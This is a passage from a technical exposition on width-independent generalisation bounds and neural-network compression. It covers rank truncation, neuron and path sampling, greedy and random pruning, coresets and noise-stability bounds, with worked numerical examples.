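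The proof begins by compressing the first layer's matrix. At most F²/ε² of its singular values can exceed ε, since their squares add up to at most F². Dropping the others changes the matrix by at most ε in spectral norm. The first layer then maps every input into a space of at most F²/ε² dimensions, whatever its width. Magen and Shamir treat everything after it as an arbitrary function with Lipschitz constant Λ on that space.

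That last step makes the bound very expensive. To approximate every such function, the proof divides the space into small cells and chooses a value for each, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. The number of examples sufficient for accuracy ε is

(ΛF/ε)^(cΛ²F²/ε²),

where c is a constant. If ΛF and c were both 1, an accuracy of 0.1 would take 10¹⁰⁰ examples, and an accuracy of 0.05 about 10⁵²⁰. A bound proportional to 1/ε² would go from 100 to 400.

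Magen and Shamir prove that this exponential number of examples is unavoidable if the function after the first matrix can be any function with the given Lipschitz constant. Real networks apply an activation to each neuron separately, which is far more restrictive, so the lower bound does not show that real networks need so many examples. For such activations, Magen and Shamir also give a width-independent bound on the number of examples, proportional to 1/ε² at any fixed depth, up to logarithmic factors. This bound again contains the product of Frobenius norms, multiplied by further spectral norms.

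Limiting the first layer's distance from initialisation does not make its width irrelevant. Magen and Shamir construct an initial matrix with a very small spectral norm that tags each input with its own number. A change of Frobenius norm at most 1 then adds a list of all the desired labels to every hidden representation, and a fixed function picks the label at the position given by the input's number. With enough width and input dimension, this construction fits any labels on any number of inputs.

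A variant of the construction gives a learning problem whose loss is a convex function of the matrix's outputs. For some matrices near the initial one, training and true loss can then differ widely no matter how many examples there are. But stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after one example at a time, comes within ε of the best achievable loss after about Λ²F²/ε² examples, where Λ is now the Lipschitz constant of the loss. So a bound that must hold for every matrix within the norm limit can fail even when an ordinary training method provably works.

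## Keeping a random sample of the neurons

The width-independent bounds suggest that a narrow layer could replace a wide one whose Frobenius norm is small. The simplest way to build such a layer is to keep a random sample of the neurons and scale up their outputs to make up for the missing ones. In *Approximation power of random neural networks* (2019), Bailey, Ji and colleagues trace this sampling argument to a lemma of Maurey, which Pisier published in 1980, and to Barron, who applied it to neural networks in 1993.

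### The sampling argument for one hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden ReLU layer, in which neuron j has incoming weights a_j and outgoing weights b_j. Its output is

f(x) = Σ_j b_j φ(a_j·x).

The contribution of neuron j has length at most |a_j||b_j||x|, so the product |a_j||b_j| limits its influence. We draw k neurons with replacement, picking neuron j each time with probability p_j = |a_j||b_j|/S, where S is the sum of these products over all neurons. We then divide the contribution of each drawn neuron by k p_j and add up the results.

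As in Daniely and Granot's matrix sketches, this division makes the expected output exactly f(x). It remains to bound the spread. The squared length of one rescaled contribution, averaged over the draw, is

Σ_j p_j × (|b_j| φ(a_j·x) / p_j)² ≤ Σ_j |a_j|²|b_j|²|x|² / p_j = S²|x|².

Averaging k independent draws divides the variance by k, so

expected squared error at x ≤ S²|x|²/k.

The original width does not appear in the bound. The bound holds at each input, so it also holds for the average over any set of inputs. At least one sample of neurons must have an error no larger than the average over all samples, so a compressed network that meets the bound exists.

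A sample with low error is easy to find. The chance that the mean squared error exceeds twice its expected value is at most one half, so the probability that at least one of ten independent draws stays within that limit is at least 99.9%. Bailey and colleagues also show that in 99% of draws, the root-mean-square error is at most about four times S|x|/√k.

The number of draws needed depends on the sampling probabilities. Suppose one neuron out of 4,096 has |a_j||b_j| = 5 and the others have equal values that sum to 5. Then S² is 100. If every neuron were equally likely to be drawn, about 102,400 would take the place of S², and the same guarantee would take about a thousand times as many draws.

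S is at most the product of the Frobenius norms F₁ and F₂ of the two weight matrices. Reaching a root-mean-square error of ε therefore takes at most (F₁F₂|x|/ε)² neurons. Vardi and colleagues' Frobenius-norm bound on the number of training examples has the same form.

### The norms of the sampled network

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. We can therefore rescale each drawn neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. The product of the two lengths must be S/k, so each length is √(S/k). The new first matrix has k rows of squared length S/k, so its squared Frobenius norm is S, whatever the value of k. The same holds for the second matrix, which has k columns of squared length S/k.

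If we balance the original network in the same way, each of its two squared Frobenius norms is also S. Without balancing, the product of its two Frobenius norms is at least S. Sampling therefore never increases this product, so the bounds that contain it are no worse for the compressed network. Merging repeated draws of a neuron into one doesn't change these norms.

The spectral norm is less predictable, because the drawn neurons may happen to point in similar directions. Let A be the first matrix of the balanced original and Â its sampled version. The squared spectral norm of A is the spectral norm of AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. ÂᵀÂ is an average of k independent random matrices, each with spectral norm S and expected value AᵀA. The matrix Chernoff inequality limits how far such an average can exceed its expected value. If A has stable rank r, it gives

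probability that the squared spectral norm more than doubles ≤ 2r × exp(−0.386 k/r).

This probability is at most δ once k reaches about 2.6 r ln(2r/δ). For a stable rank of r = 10 and δ = 0.01, that is 197 neurons. The same inequality holds for the second matrix, with its own stable rank.

A sample of k neurons cannot work if k is less than the stable rank r. A matrix with k rows has a stable rank of at most k, so if the Frobenius norm stays fixed, the spectral norm must rise when k is below r.

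### A layer of 4,096 neurons

Suppose the original layer has 4,096 neurons, S is 10 and inputs have length 1. The guaranteed root-mean-square error is 10/√k.

| Root-mean-square error | Neurons drawn | Share of the original width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1,600 | 39% |
| 0.156 | 4,096 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 244% |

Reaching an error of 0.1 would take more draws than there are neurons, so the theorem does not guarantee any compression at that error. Merging repeats would help only slightly, since 10,000 uniform draws would still select about 3,740 different neurons.

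Whether an error of 0.5 is small depends on the length of the output. If both balanced matrices have spectral norm 1, their stable rank is 10 and no output is longer than 1, so the error is at least half the length of the output. Limiting the error to a fraction ρ of the product of the spectral norms requires (r/ρ)² neurons when both balanced matrices have stable rank r. At ρ = 0.1, the sample is smaller than 4,096 neurons only if the stable rank is below 6.4.

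A typical random network before training is not compressible in this sense. With one output, its incoming weight vectors might have length 1 and its outgoing weights might have size 1/√4,096 = 1/64. Then S is 64, and the bound on the error is 1 even with 4,096 draws. The method needs a network with a much smaller S.

Agreement on all inputs requires more sampled neurons than agreement on average. For a network with one output, the expected value of the largest error over all inputs of length at most 1 is at most 4S/√k. The proof uses the Rademacher argument, but treats the sampled neurons as the data and the inputs as the functions. At S = 10, the bound requires 6,400 draws for an error of 0.5, compared with 400 for agreement on average. Bailey and colleagues exchange the roles of neurons and inputs in the same way. The number of neurons in their theorem also grows with the square of the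 input dimension, but their sampled weights are Gaussian and get longer as the dimension grows.

With random sampling, halving the error takes four times as many neurons. For analytic activations, a method that matches derivatives can make the error fall much faster.

### Sampling paths through several layers

Sampling a deep network layer by layer raises the same problem that Daniely and Granot had with activation functions. After we sample the first hidden layer, the input to a neuron in the second is correct on average but noisy, and the ReLU can turn that noise into a systematic error.

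Errors can also grow as they pass through later layers, so the early layers must be more accurate. If each later matrix has spectral norm 3.2, every extra layer divides the error we can allow in the first layer by 3.2 and multiplies the number of neurons needed there by about ten.

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) studies very wide networks in which the neurons in each layer behave like draws from a common distribution. It builds a narrower network by sampling from those distributions layer by layer. The width this requires can grow quickly with depth, because it is a polynomial in quantities such as the input dimension and the inverse error, raised to a power proportional to the number of layers.

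Barron and Klusowski (2018), in *Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks*, avoid this exponential growth by sampling whole paths. A path starts at the output, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at one input coordinate. Its weight is the product of the absolute values of the network weights along it. They handle signs by giving each neuron a positive and a negative copy, so that all network weights can be non-negative.

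Let V be the sum of all path weights. Dividing a path's weight by V gives its probability. Because a path's weight is a product, we can draw a path one step at a time, with each step depending only on the current neuron. Barron and Klusowski draw M paths and count how often each connection occurs. If 20 paths pass through a neuron and 5 of them continue to a particular neuron in the next layer towards the input, that connection gets weight 5/20. Multiplying the final output by V restores the scale.

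M paths visit at most M neurons in any layer, which Barron and Klusowski fit into 2M places, M for each sign. For a network with L weight matrices and input coordinates between −1 and 1, some draw achieves

root-mean-square error ≤ L v / √M

under any distribution of inputs. The number v equals √V times an average, over the layers, of the total path weight on either side of each layer. It is never smaller than V.

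The proof replaces the original weights with the sampled ones one layer at a time, starting at the output. Each replacement changes one layer's averages by a random amount that shrinks like 1/√M. The sampled layers nearer the output cannot magnify the change, because the weights into each neuron add up to 1. Adding the changes for all layers gives the factor L. With v = 10, reaching an error of 0.5 takes 10,000 paths when L = 5 and 40,000 when L = 10.

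However, V is often enormous because path sampling ignores any cancellation between positive and negative weights. In a layer of 1,000 neurons whose incoming weights are each about ±1/√1,000, the absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to about 32, so each such layer multiplies V by about 32. If the signs are random, the layer's square weight matrix has a spectral norm of only about 2.

The sampled networks fit directly into the counting argument, since whole-number counts determine all their weights. The logarithm of the number of possible networks is at most

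(L − 2) M ln(2M) + M ln(8e × input dimension),

however wide the original was. For M = 10,000, L = 5 and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture, this is about 408,000. With 50,000 training examples, the counting theorem would then bound the generalisation gap by 2.0, or 200%. Even with a v as small as 10, the result is vacuous.

### Choosing neurons greedily

Random sampling ignores what the neurons already chosen have in common. In *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020), Ye, Gong and colleagues instead start with an empty layer and repeatedly add the neuron from the original network that lowers the training loss most. The compressed layer's output is the average of the chosen neurons' outputs. The procedure may choose the same neuron more than once, which *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021) describes as equivalent to changing that neuron's outgoing weight.

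For a network with one hidden layer, Ye and colleagues prove that after n steps

training loss ≤ best loss of any weighted average of the original neurons + constant/n.

The loss is half the mean squared error, so this is the same rate as for random sampling. But the loss can fall faster with greedy selection when the original network is large enough. If weighted averages of its neurons can fit the training labels exactly, even after any small change to the labels, the loss falls like 1/n². Going from 100 to 1,000 neurons would then divide it by about 100 instead of 10. Each greedy step can pick a neuron that corrects the current error, which a random draw cannot take into account.

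The faster rate depends on a demanding condition, roughly that there are more independent neurons than training examples. Ye and colleagues show that sufficiently wide networks meet this condition under certain assumptions about training, including a smooth activation. In a simulation with 1,000 original neurons, the loss of the selected networks fell at the 1/n² rate, while the loss of networks of the same sizes trained from scratch fell at 1/n.

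The guarantee only covers how well the selected network fits the training labels, so the network need not reproduce the original function. It could differ from the original on new inputs, or even fit the training examples better. This makes greedy selection less useful for transferring a generalisation bound from one network to the other.

Ye and colleagues show that the reverse procedure, which starts with the full layer and repeatedly deletes the least useful neuron, doesn't have these guarantees. Both procedures reuse existing neurons, so they depend on which neurons are available. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) proves a related limit for random, untrained networks. Deleting neurons from such a network is likely to leave a good approximation of a target only if the network is wide enough, and the required width grows as the permitted error shrinks.

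For deep networks, Ye and colleagues apply the selection one layer at a time, without a proof, and then train the result further. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, they reduced ResNet-34's computation from 3.68 to 2.64 billion operations per picture. The smaller network's accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 73.4% for the original. For MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, cutting the computation from 314 to 170 million operations lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.4%.

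The surviving weights carried useful information. When Ye and colleagues reset the smaller MobileNetV2 to random weights and trained it again, it reached only 69.0% accuracy. Starting from a larger original also helped. Three networks of different sizes were each compressed to about 96 million operations, and the resulting accuracies, from the largest original to the smallest, were 66.2%, 65.6% and 64.9%.

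### Sampling single weights

*Data-Dependent Coresets for Compressing Neural Networks with Applications to Generalization Bounds* (Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues, 2018) uses data to choose the sampling probabilities. A coreset is a small weighted subset used in place of a larger set. Here the larger set is one neuron's incoming weights, so the main method makes the weight matrices sparse without narrowing the layers. An extension also removes neurons that output zero on all the sampled inputs.

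For each neuron, the algorithm treats positive and negative incoming weights separately. It runs some held-out inputs through the network and records the largest share that each weight contributes to the neuron's total positive or negative input. It then samples weights with probabilities proportional to these shares and divides each sampled weight by its expected number of draws. A large weight from a neuron that is rarely active may therefore get a low probability.

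With probability at least 1 − δ, every output of the compressed network on a new random input, not just a training input, is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the original network's. Baykal and colleagues combine this guarantee with Arora and colleagues' counting argument to get a generalisation bound for the compressed network.

Guaranteeing a small relative error requires sampling many weights when a neuron's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron receives +3 from its positive weights and −2.9 from its negative ones, its total input is 0.1, but the absolute amounts add up to 5.9, so the ratio Δ of the absolute sum to the total is 59. A 1% error in the positive part would change the total by 30%. The number of sampled weights in the theorem is proportional to the square of the product of such ratios over the current and all later layers.

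El Cheairi and colleagues object that this number can exceed the size of the original network. Δ can grow in proportion to the width, in which case the guaranteed size can be of order

depth³ × width^(2 × depth − 1),

compared with depth × width² weights in the original. At depth 3 and width 1,000, these expressions are 2.7 × 10¹⁶ and 3 million. They add that Baykal and colleagues do not say how Δ depends on the network's dimensions, so the theorem doesn't establish any particular level of compression.

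The problem arises even without extreme cancellation. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, and set Δ and the other data-dependent factors in the formula to 1. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the theorem still allows about 7,000 sampled weights per neuron, whereas a neuron with 1,000 inputs has only 1,000 weights before compression.

In practice, the algorithm does better than its guarantee. Baykal and colleagues tested fully connected networks with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 1,000 neurons. They reduced networks for two simple image datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, to about 15% of their size without a significant loss of accuracy. Networks for CIFAR-10 shrank to about 50%.

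### Removing neurons at random in a greedy order

In a paper at the learning theory conference COLT in 2026, El Cheairi and colleagues combine random removal with a greedy choice of which neuron to treat next. Their theorems apply when the network keeps a chosen fraction of its neurons or weights, and the only assumption about the data is a limit on the length of the inputs.

Let p be the fraction of neurons to keep. The algorithm treats a neuron by multiplying its outgoing weights by a random factor h, which is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. At each step, it calculates for each untreated neuron how much treating it would change the loss on average, then treats the neuron with the smallest change. It stops after treating 99% of the neurons in the layer. About a fraction 1 − p of the treated neurons get h = 0 and are removed. The algorithm does not retrain the network.

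The average value of h is p × 1/p = 1, so the replacement is unbiased. To see why this helps, treat the loss as a function of h, with slope G and curvature C at h = 1. Near that point,

loss(h) ≈ loss(1) + (h − 1) G + ½ (h − 1)² C.

The average of h − 1 is zero, which removes the term with G. The average of (h − 1)² is (1 − p)/p, so the expected change in the loss is C(1 − p)/(2p). Deleting the neuron outright would set h to 0 and change the loss by −G + C/2. Over thousands of deletions, first-order changes like −G could all push the output in the same direction.

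Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, also ranks weights by the curvature of the loss. It ignores the slope because it assumes training has reached a minimum, where the slope is zero. Each deletion moves the network away from that minimum, so the method needs further training between steps. Random replacement removes the slope term without assuming the network is at a minimum.

The greedy rule then keeps the curvature term small. El Cheairi and colleagues bound the sum of the curvatures over all untreated neurons, so at least one neuron must have a curvature no more than twice the average. That average can rise as fewer neurons remain untreated, so the algorithm leaves the last 1% untreated.

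### How wide the layers must be

Consider a weight matrix that receives signals from n_in neurons and sends signals to n_out. El Cheairi and colleagues assume that no weight is larger than c₂ divided by the square root of the larger of these two numbers. If n_in is larger and the incoming signal has length at most θ, treating the n_in neurons adds a mean squared error of at most about

198 × ((1 − p)/p) × c₂² θ² × n_out/n_in.

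The number 198 comes from stopping at 99%. The error is small only if the matrix has far more inputs than outputs. Intuitively, each output then adds up many small signals, so the random changes largely average out.

The greedy order does not improve this guarantee. If we instead toss an independent coin for each neuron and use the same factors h, the random errors are uncorrelated, and adding up their variances gives the same formula without the 198. The greedy order may still help in practice because it uses the data, but the proof does not account for that.

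The theorem also covers a hidden layer that is much wider than the layers on either side. Both the next layer's width and the geometric mean of the two neighbouring widths must be small relative to the hidden layer's width. How small they must be depends on powers of the spectral norms that grow with depth. In this case the activation needs a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU.

Suppose the network has m layers with spectral norms at most c, and inputs have length at most 1. For any p and any error level ξ between 0 and 1, if the treated layers are wide enough and satisfy these ratios, a compressed network exists that keeps at most a fraction 0.01 + 1.01p of the neurons in those layers and has

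mean squared difference from the original ≤ c^(2m) (1 + ξ)^m ξ.

For p = 0.3, at most 31.3% of the treated neurons remain. The 2025 preprint omits the 0.01 from the theorem and inverts a fraction in one of the width conditions, but its proof supports the version given here. El Cheairi and colleagues prove similar results for removing individual weights, rounding weights to a few values, and removing whole filters from convolutional networks.

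The theorem requires far more inputs per output than ordinary networks have. For ResMLP, whose spectral norms reach 3.2, El Cheairi and colleagues measured c₂ ≈ 20.5. With p = 0.3 and ξ = 0.1, the constants in the proof then require about 7.6 million inputs for every output of a treated matrix. Using independent coin tosses would reduce this to about 20,000, which is still more than a typical layer has.

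The factor c^(2m) is a further problem in deep networks. For four layers, it is about 11,000 with ResMLP's spectral norm and about 840,000 with TinyBERT's norm of 5.5. For ten layers, it is about 10¹⁰ and 6 × 10¹⁴, respectively. We can offset this factor by choosing a smaller ξ, but the required width ratio grows like 1/ξ².

The bound looks more reasonable when compared with c^m, the upper limit on the length of the original network's output. With ξ = 0.1 and four layers, the root-mean-square error is at most 38% of c^m, although actual outputs may be far shorter than c^m.

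### A mask that raises the spectral norm

The usual way to follow an error through a compressed network is to multiply by the spectral norms of its matrices. El Cheairi and colleagues give an example in which removing weights makes such a norm much larger. They consider an n × n matrix with independent random entries between −c/√n and c/√n. Its spectral norm is of order c, because positive and negative entries largely cancel. Setting the negative entries to zero removes this cancellation, so the norm becomes much larger.

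About half of the entries remain, and the average entry is now c/(4√n) instead of zero. When the input vector has equal coordinates, each output sums n entries with this average, so the matrix stretches the vector by about c√n/4. The spectral norm rises from about 1.2c to 7.9c for n = 1,000, and to about 25c for n = 10,000. A product of several such norms would make the error bound useless.

El Cheairi and colleagues think their algorithm is unlikely to produce such a pattern, but they cannot rule it out. The matrix Chernoff inequality applies to Maurey's sampling because the draws are independent. In the greedy algorithm, each choice depends on earlier ones, and the available tools for random matrices provide little information about the result.

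They therefore control the length of the signals instead of the norms of the matrices. After each compressed matrix and its activation, or after each compressed pair, the network shrinks the output of layer ℓ to length c^ℓ if it is longer. The original network's output at that layer is never longer than c^ℓ, so this shrinking cannot move the compressed network's output further from it.

This projection lets the proof use the original spectral norms throughout. But the compressed network contains an operation that the original lacks, and its weight matrices may still have large norms. A norm-based generalisation bound could therefore be worse for the compressed network than for the original, which cannot happen with the Frobenius norms in Maurey's method.

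### Simulations with wider and wider layers

El Cheairi and colleagues tested their algorithm on house prices in California and on small pictures of handwritten digits. For neuron removal, they trained fully connected ReLU networks with a first hidden layer of up to 1,000 neurons and a second of 20. They applied the algorithm to 90% of the neurons in the first hidden layer with p = 0.3, which leaves about 37% of that layer's neurons on average. They trained several networks at each width and pruned each one 50 times.

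The mean squared difference between the original and pruned outputs, divided by c^(2m), fell steadily as the first hidden layer became wider. The pruned networks' predictions on test data also improved. Maurey's bound would suggest this if S does not grow too quickly. Keeping 37% of a layer leaves 37 neurons at a width of 100 but 370 at a width of 1,000, and a larger sample gives a smaller error.

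In the tests, the pruned networks came closer to the originals as width grew, as predicted, but the tests did not meet the theorem's conditions. The second weight matrix had at most 50 inputs per output, far below the ratios that the proof needs. The simulations also omitted the projections that the proof uses to control the pruned networks' outputs.

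## Lowering the rank of the weight matrices

Sampling and greedy removal narrow a layer directly. Other compression proofs keep every neuron and reduce the number of parameters in the weight matrices. The simplest lowers the rank of each matrix and shows how the stable rank and the product of spectral norms enter a generalisation bound.

### Dropping small singular values

Let a weight matrix have spectral norm S, Frobenius norm F and stable rank r = F²/S². Arora and colleagues prove that, for any δ between 0 and 1, setting every singular value below δS to zero changes the matrix by at most δS in spectral norm and leaves a rank of at most r/δ².

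The proof uses the same argument as Magen and Shamir's compression of the first layer. The difference between the old and new matrices has only the dropped singular values, so its spectral norm is below δS. Each of the k surviving singular values is at least δS, so their squares add up to at least kδ²S². That sum is at most F², which gives k ≤ r/δ².

Suppose a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has stable rank 25. With δ = 0.5, at most 100 singular values remain. The two thin matrices then hold at most 2 × 1,024 × 100 = 204,800 numbers, compared with 1,048,576 in the original. Factoring saves space only if the rank is below 512, so the lemma guarantees a saving only when δ is above about 0.22.

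The true rank can be far below this limit. For Ipsen and Saibaba's matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, δ = 0.1 gives a limit of 133, but only four singular values are 0.1 or more.

### A second proof of the spectral margin bound

Arora and colleagues use this lemma to derive the margin bound of Neyshabur and colleagues from the counting theorem. Take a ReLU network with L matrices, width h and inputs of length at most B, and let ΠS be the product of its spectral norms. Truncating every matrix at the same δ gives each layer a relative change of at most δ. By the perturbation formula, the output then changes by at most

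2.718 × B × ΠS × Lδ.

Setting δ = γ/(3BLΠS) keeps this change below γ. The difference between any two scores then changes by at most √2 × γ, so every example with a margin larger than that is still classified correctly.

With this δ, a layer of stable rank r has rank at most 9r(BLΠS/γ)² after truncation. Each unit of rank takes up to 2h numbers to store, so the number of parameters in the whole network is at most

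q = 18hL² × (BΠS/γ)² × (sum of the stable ranks).

After rounding the parameters to a fine grid, the counting theorem gives a generalisation gap of order √(q/m) for m training examples. Up to constants and logarithms, this is

BΠS × L × √(h × sum of the stable ranks) / (γ√m).

The input length B is squared inside q. The square appears in Neyshabur and colleagues' theorem and in the appendix of Arora and colleagues' later paper, but the main text of the later paper omits it. The omission must be a slip. If we double all inputs and halve the first matrix, the outputs stay the same, so the bound must too. This requires B and ΠS to appear with the same power.

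The factor h appears in Neyshabur and colleagues' proof because the weights of a wide layer tolerate little noise, and in the compression proof because each unit of rank takes more numbers to store in a wider layer. Truncation limits the change in output for every input of length at most B, so here the bound extends to the original network.

### Why the worst case ruins the bound

For ten layers with spectral norm 2 and stable rank 25, inputs of length 1 and γ = 1, the product of the spectral norms is 1,024, so δ is 1/30,720, or about 0.00003. The lemma then limits the rank of each matrix to about 24 billion. This is no restriction on a matrix with 1,024 rows, whose rank can't exceed 1,024 anyway.

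The rank limit stays high even if the spectral norms are small. The output is never longer than BΠS, so if BΠS is below γ, no example has a large enough margin. In any useful case, then, δ is at most 1/(3L). For ten layers this is 1/30, which makes the rank limit at least 900 times the stable rank. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix must have rank below 512 to save any space, so the proof cannot guarantee a saving for such a matrix in a ten-layer network, whatever its weights.

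Neyshabur and colleagues compare their bound with a classical one based on the number of parameters, in which L²h² takes the place of q. If BΠS/γ is about 1, their bound is smaller when the stable ranks are below h/L, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten layers of 1,024 neurons, h/L is about 102, so a stable rank of 25 would be low enough. But with spectral norms of 2, the factor (BΠS/γ)² is about a million, and the classical bound is far smaller.

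### A bottleneck that leaves the layers wide

Truncation doesn't remove any neurons, because each number in the linear bottleneck is generally a weighted sum of the outputs of all neurons in the previous layer.

Low rank does allow a narrower layer in some cases. If a layer has no activation function, its width can be reduced to the rank of its incoming matrix. If a ReLU layer's incoming matrix has rank one, neuron j outputs φ(u_j t), where φ is the ReLU function and t is a number computed from the input. This output is a multiple of φ(t) when u_j is positive and of φ(−t) when u_j is negative, so two neurons can replace the layer exactly.

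At rank two, the incoming weight vectors lie in a plane but can point in 1,000 different directions, so an exact replacement may need 1,000 neurons. We can build an approximate replacement by spreading N directions evenly around the plane, turning each weight vector to the nearest direction and merging the neurons that then point the same way. Each vector turns by at most π/N radians. For inputs of length 1, the output changes by at most π/N times the sum, over all neurons, of the length of the incoming weight vector times the length of the outgoing one.

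This is the same sum that determines the error of random sampling. If the sum is 10, merging down to 100 neurons gives an error of at most 0.31, while sampling 100 neurons gives a root-mean-square error of up to 1. However, the number of neurons needed to cover all directions this finely grows exponentially with the rank, and at rank 10 it would be more than ten trillion.

### Errors that behave like noise

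The truncation proof assumes that every later matrix stretches the error as much as it can. Arora and colleagues avoid this assumption by compressing matrices in a way that makes the error random. A matrix may stretch a random error much less than it stretches the signal from a real input, because that signal can lie mostly along the directions the matrix stretches most.

To measure this difference, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation |x| in every coordinate to an input x of a matrix A. The noise sensitivity is the average squared change in the output divided by the squared length of Ax. It equals F²|x|²/|Ax|², where F is the Frobenius norm of A, and is never less than the stable rank of A.

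Suppose A is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with stable rank 20, and x points in the direction that A stretches most. The squared length of the noise is 1,000 times that of the signal before multiplication by A and 20 times afterwards, so this one matrix reduces the noise's relative squared length fiftyfold.

### Replacing a matrix with random projections

Before anyone sees the training data, the compression algorithm draws N matrices of the same shape as A, setting each entry to +1 or −1 at random with equal probability. These sign matrices are part of the helper string, so they don't add to the parameter count.

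Once training has produced A, the algorithm multiplies each sign matrix by A entry by entry, adds up the products and stores the total. To rebuild A, it multiplies each sign matrix by its stored total and averages the N results. For example, if A has rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), the sign matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, so it contributes 6 times itself to the average. The average contribution over all 16 possible sign matrices is exactly A.

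Let Â be the rebuilt matrix. If N is of order ln(1/η)/ε², then for any fixed vectors u and x,

|u·(Â − A)x| ≤ εF|u||x|

with probability at least 1 − η. The number N does not depend on the size of the matrix. For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.000001, it is about 1,400, ignoring a constant.

This inequality limits the error in one output direction. The error over all h directions together can be √h times as large, so a wide layer needs a smaller ε. Also, Â usually has full rank and few zeros. The compressed network stores fewer parameters, but it has as many neurons as the original and runs no faster.

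Arora and colleagues use a linear classifier to show why they prefer projections to sampling single weights. Sampling gives a wrong answer on some fraction of inputs, and halving that fraction requires twice as many weights. If the classifier and its inputs have length 1, the margin is γ and there are m training examples, the error bound is of order (1/(γ²m))^(1/3). With projections, the number of parameters grows only with the logarithm of the failure rate, and the exponent in the bound rises from 1/3 to 1/2. At γ = 0.1 and m = 50,000, the two expressions are 0.13 for sampling and 0.045 for projections.

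### Four properties of the trained network

The required ε depends on four quantities, which Arora and colleagues measure on the training inputs.

The layer cushion μ_i is the largest number for which |Az| ≥ μ_i F|z| for every vector z that reaches layer i from a training example, where A is the layer's weight matrix and F is its Frobenius norm. It cannot exceed 1/√r, where r is the stable rank of A. For a random z, the ratio |Az|/(F|z|) is typically about 1/√h, where h is the width. At width 1,000 and stable rank 20, the upper limit on the cushion is 0.22 and the typical ratio for a random z is 0.03.

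The interlayer cushion extends this comparison to several layers. If we hold fixed which ReLU neurons are active, the part of the network between layers i and j acts as a single matrix J. The interlayer cushion is the largest number μ_ij for which |Jx_i| ≥ μ_ij × (Frobenius norm of J) × |x_i|, where x_i is the signal at layer i. The theorem uses the smallest value over all j from i onwards, written μ_i→. It is at most 1/√h, because J is the identity when j = i.

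The activation contraction c is the largest factor by which the ReLU shortens a signal. If the ReLU removes half the squared length, c is √2.

Noise can also switch neurons on or off, which makes the network's output differ from J's. The interlayer smoothness ρ is larger when this effect is smaller. If the noise at layer i is 10% as long as the signal there, the network's output at layer j differs from J's by at most 10%/ρ of the signal's length at j.

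### The noise-stability bound

The proof compresses one layer at a time. When it replaces the matrix A of layer i, the error at layer j has length at most

ε_i × (Frobenius norm of J) × F × |z|.

The definition of the layer cushion implies that F|z| is at most |x_i|/μ_i, and the definition of the interlayer cushion implies that the Frobenius norm of J times |x_i| is at most |x_j|/μ_ij. The error is therefore at most ε_i/(μ_i μ_ij) times the length of the signal at layer j, a bound that contains no spectral norms.

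Choosing ε_i proportional to εμ_iμ_i→/(cL) limits each layer's contribution to ε/L of the output's length. The factor c allows for the shortening of signals by the ReLU. If ρ is at least 3L, the switching of neurons fits within the same limit, and the total error is at most ε times the length of the output. The number of parameters is at most

(72c²L²/ε²) × ln(mLh/failure probability) × Σ 1/(μ_i²μ_i→²),

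where Σ adds up the terms for all layers. Let M be the length of the longest output on the training set. An ε of order γ/M keeps the answers on all training examples with margin above γ. The counting theorem then gives

true error of the compressed network ≤ training margin error at γ + order of (cLM/γ) × √(Σ 1/(μ_i²μ_i→²) / m),

up to logarithms. This bound does not cover the original network, because all four quantities describe the training inputs only.

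This bound replaces BΠS in the truncation bound with M, and replaces the width times the stable rank with 1/(μ_i²μ_i→²). The limits on the two cushions mean that the second replacement never makes the bound smaller, so any improvement must come from M. In a network of ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, with inputs of length 1 and outputs of length 10, replacing BΠS = 1,024 with M = 10 cuts the number of parameters by a factor of about 10,000. The bound still grows with width, because μ_i→ is at most 1/√h.

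The constants remain a serious problem. Suppose a network has ten layers of width 1,000 and stable rank 20, with c = √2, 50,000 training examples and a failure probability of 1%. At ε = 1, the factor in front of the sum is about 350,000, and each layer contributes at least 20,000 to the sum. The theorem therefore allows at least seven billion parameters for a layer with only a million weights.

### Filters that share weights

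In a convolutional layer, compressing the filter separately at each position would give independent errors, but it would multiply the number of parameters by the number of positions, which is 1,024 for a 32 × 32 grid. Compressing the filter once and reusing the result would repeat the same error at every position, so the total error would no longer behave like random noise.

Arora and colleagues compromise by first drawing a random subspace of all possible filters and storing only the part of the original filter that lies in it. They then draw new random matrices inside this subspace for each position. The errors at any p positions are independent, and the number of stored parameters grows by a factor of p rather than by a factor of the number of positions. A p of about ln(1/η), or about 14 for η = 0.000001, is enough for the errors to behave almost as if they were all independent.

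The theorem keeps its form, but each layer's term gains a factor of β²(filter width/step size)², with the ratio rounded up. Here β measures how much more influence any one position has on later layers than the average position. For a filter three pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time, the factor is 9β². The compressed network uses a different filter at every position, so it is no longer an ordinary convolutional network.

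### Measurements on VGG-19

Arora and colleagues trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training picture correctly. Its accuracy on held-out pictures was 92.45%. They then added Gaussian noise, 10% as long as the input, to the input of one layer at a time. The relative error shrank rapidly as the noise passed through later layers, whereas the worst-case analysis allows it to grow.

Training greatly increased the layer cushion compared with a random network, especially from layer 8 onwards, where most of the weights are. The other properties remained favourable after training, so Arora and colleagues suggest that the layer cushion drives generalisation. They describe 1/ρ as a small constant, but the theorem requires it to be at most 1/57 for a network with 19 layers.

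The table gives their estimate of how many parameters some of the layers need.

| Layer | Weights in the layer | Parameters needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
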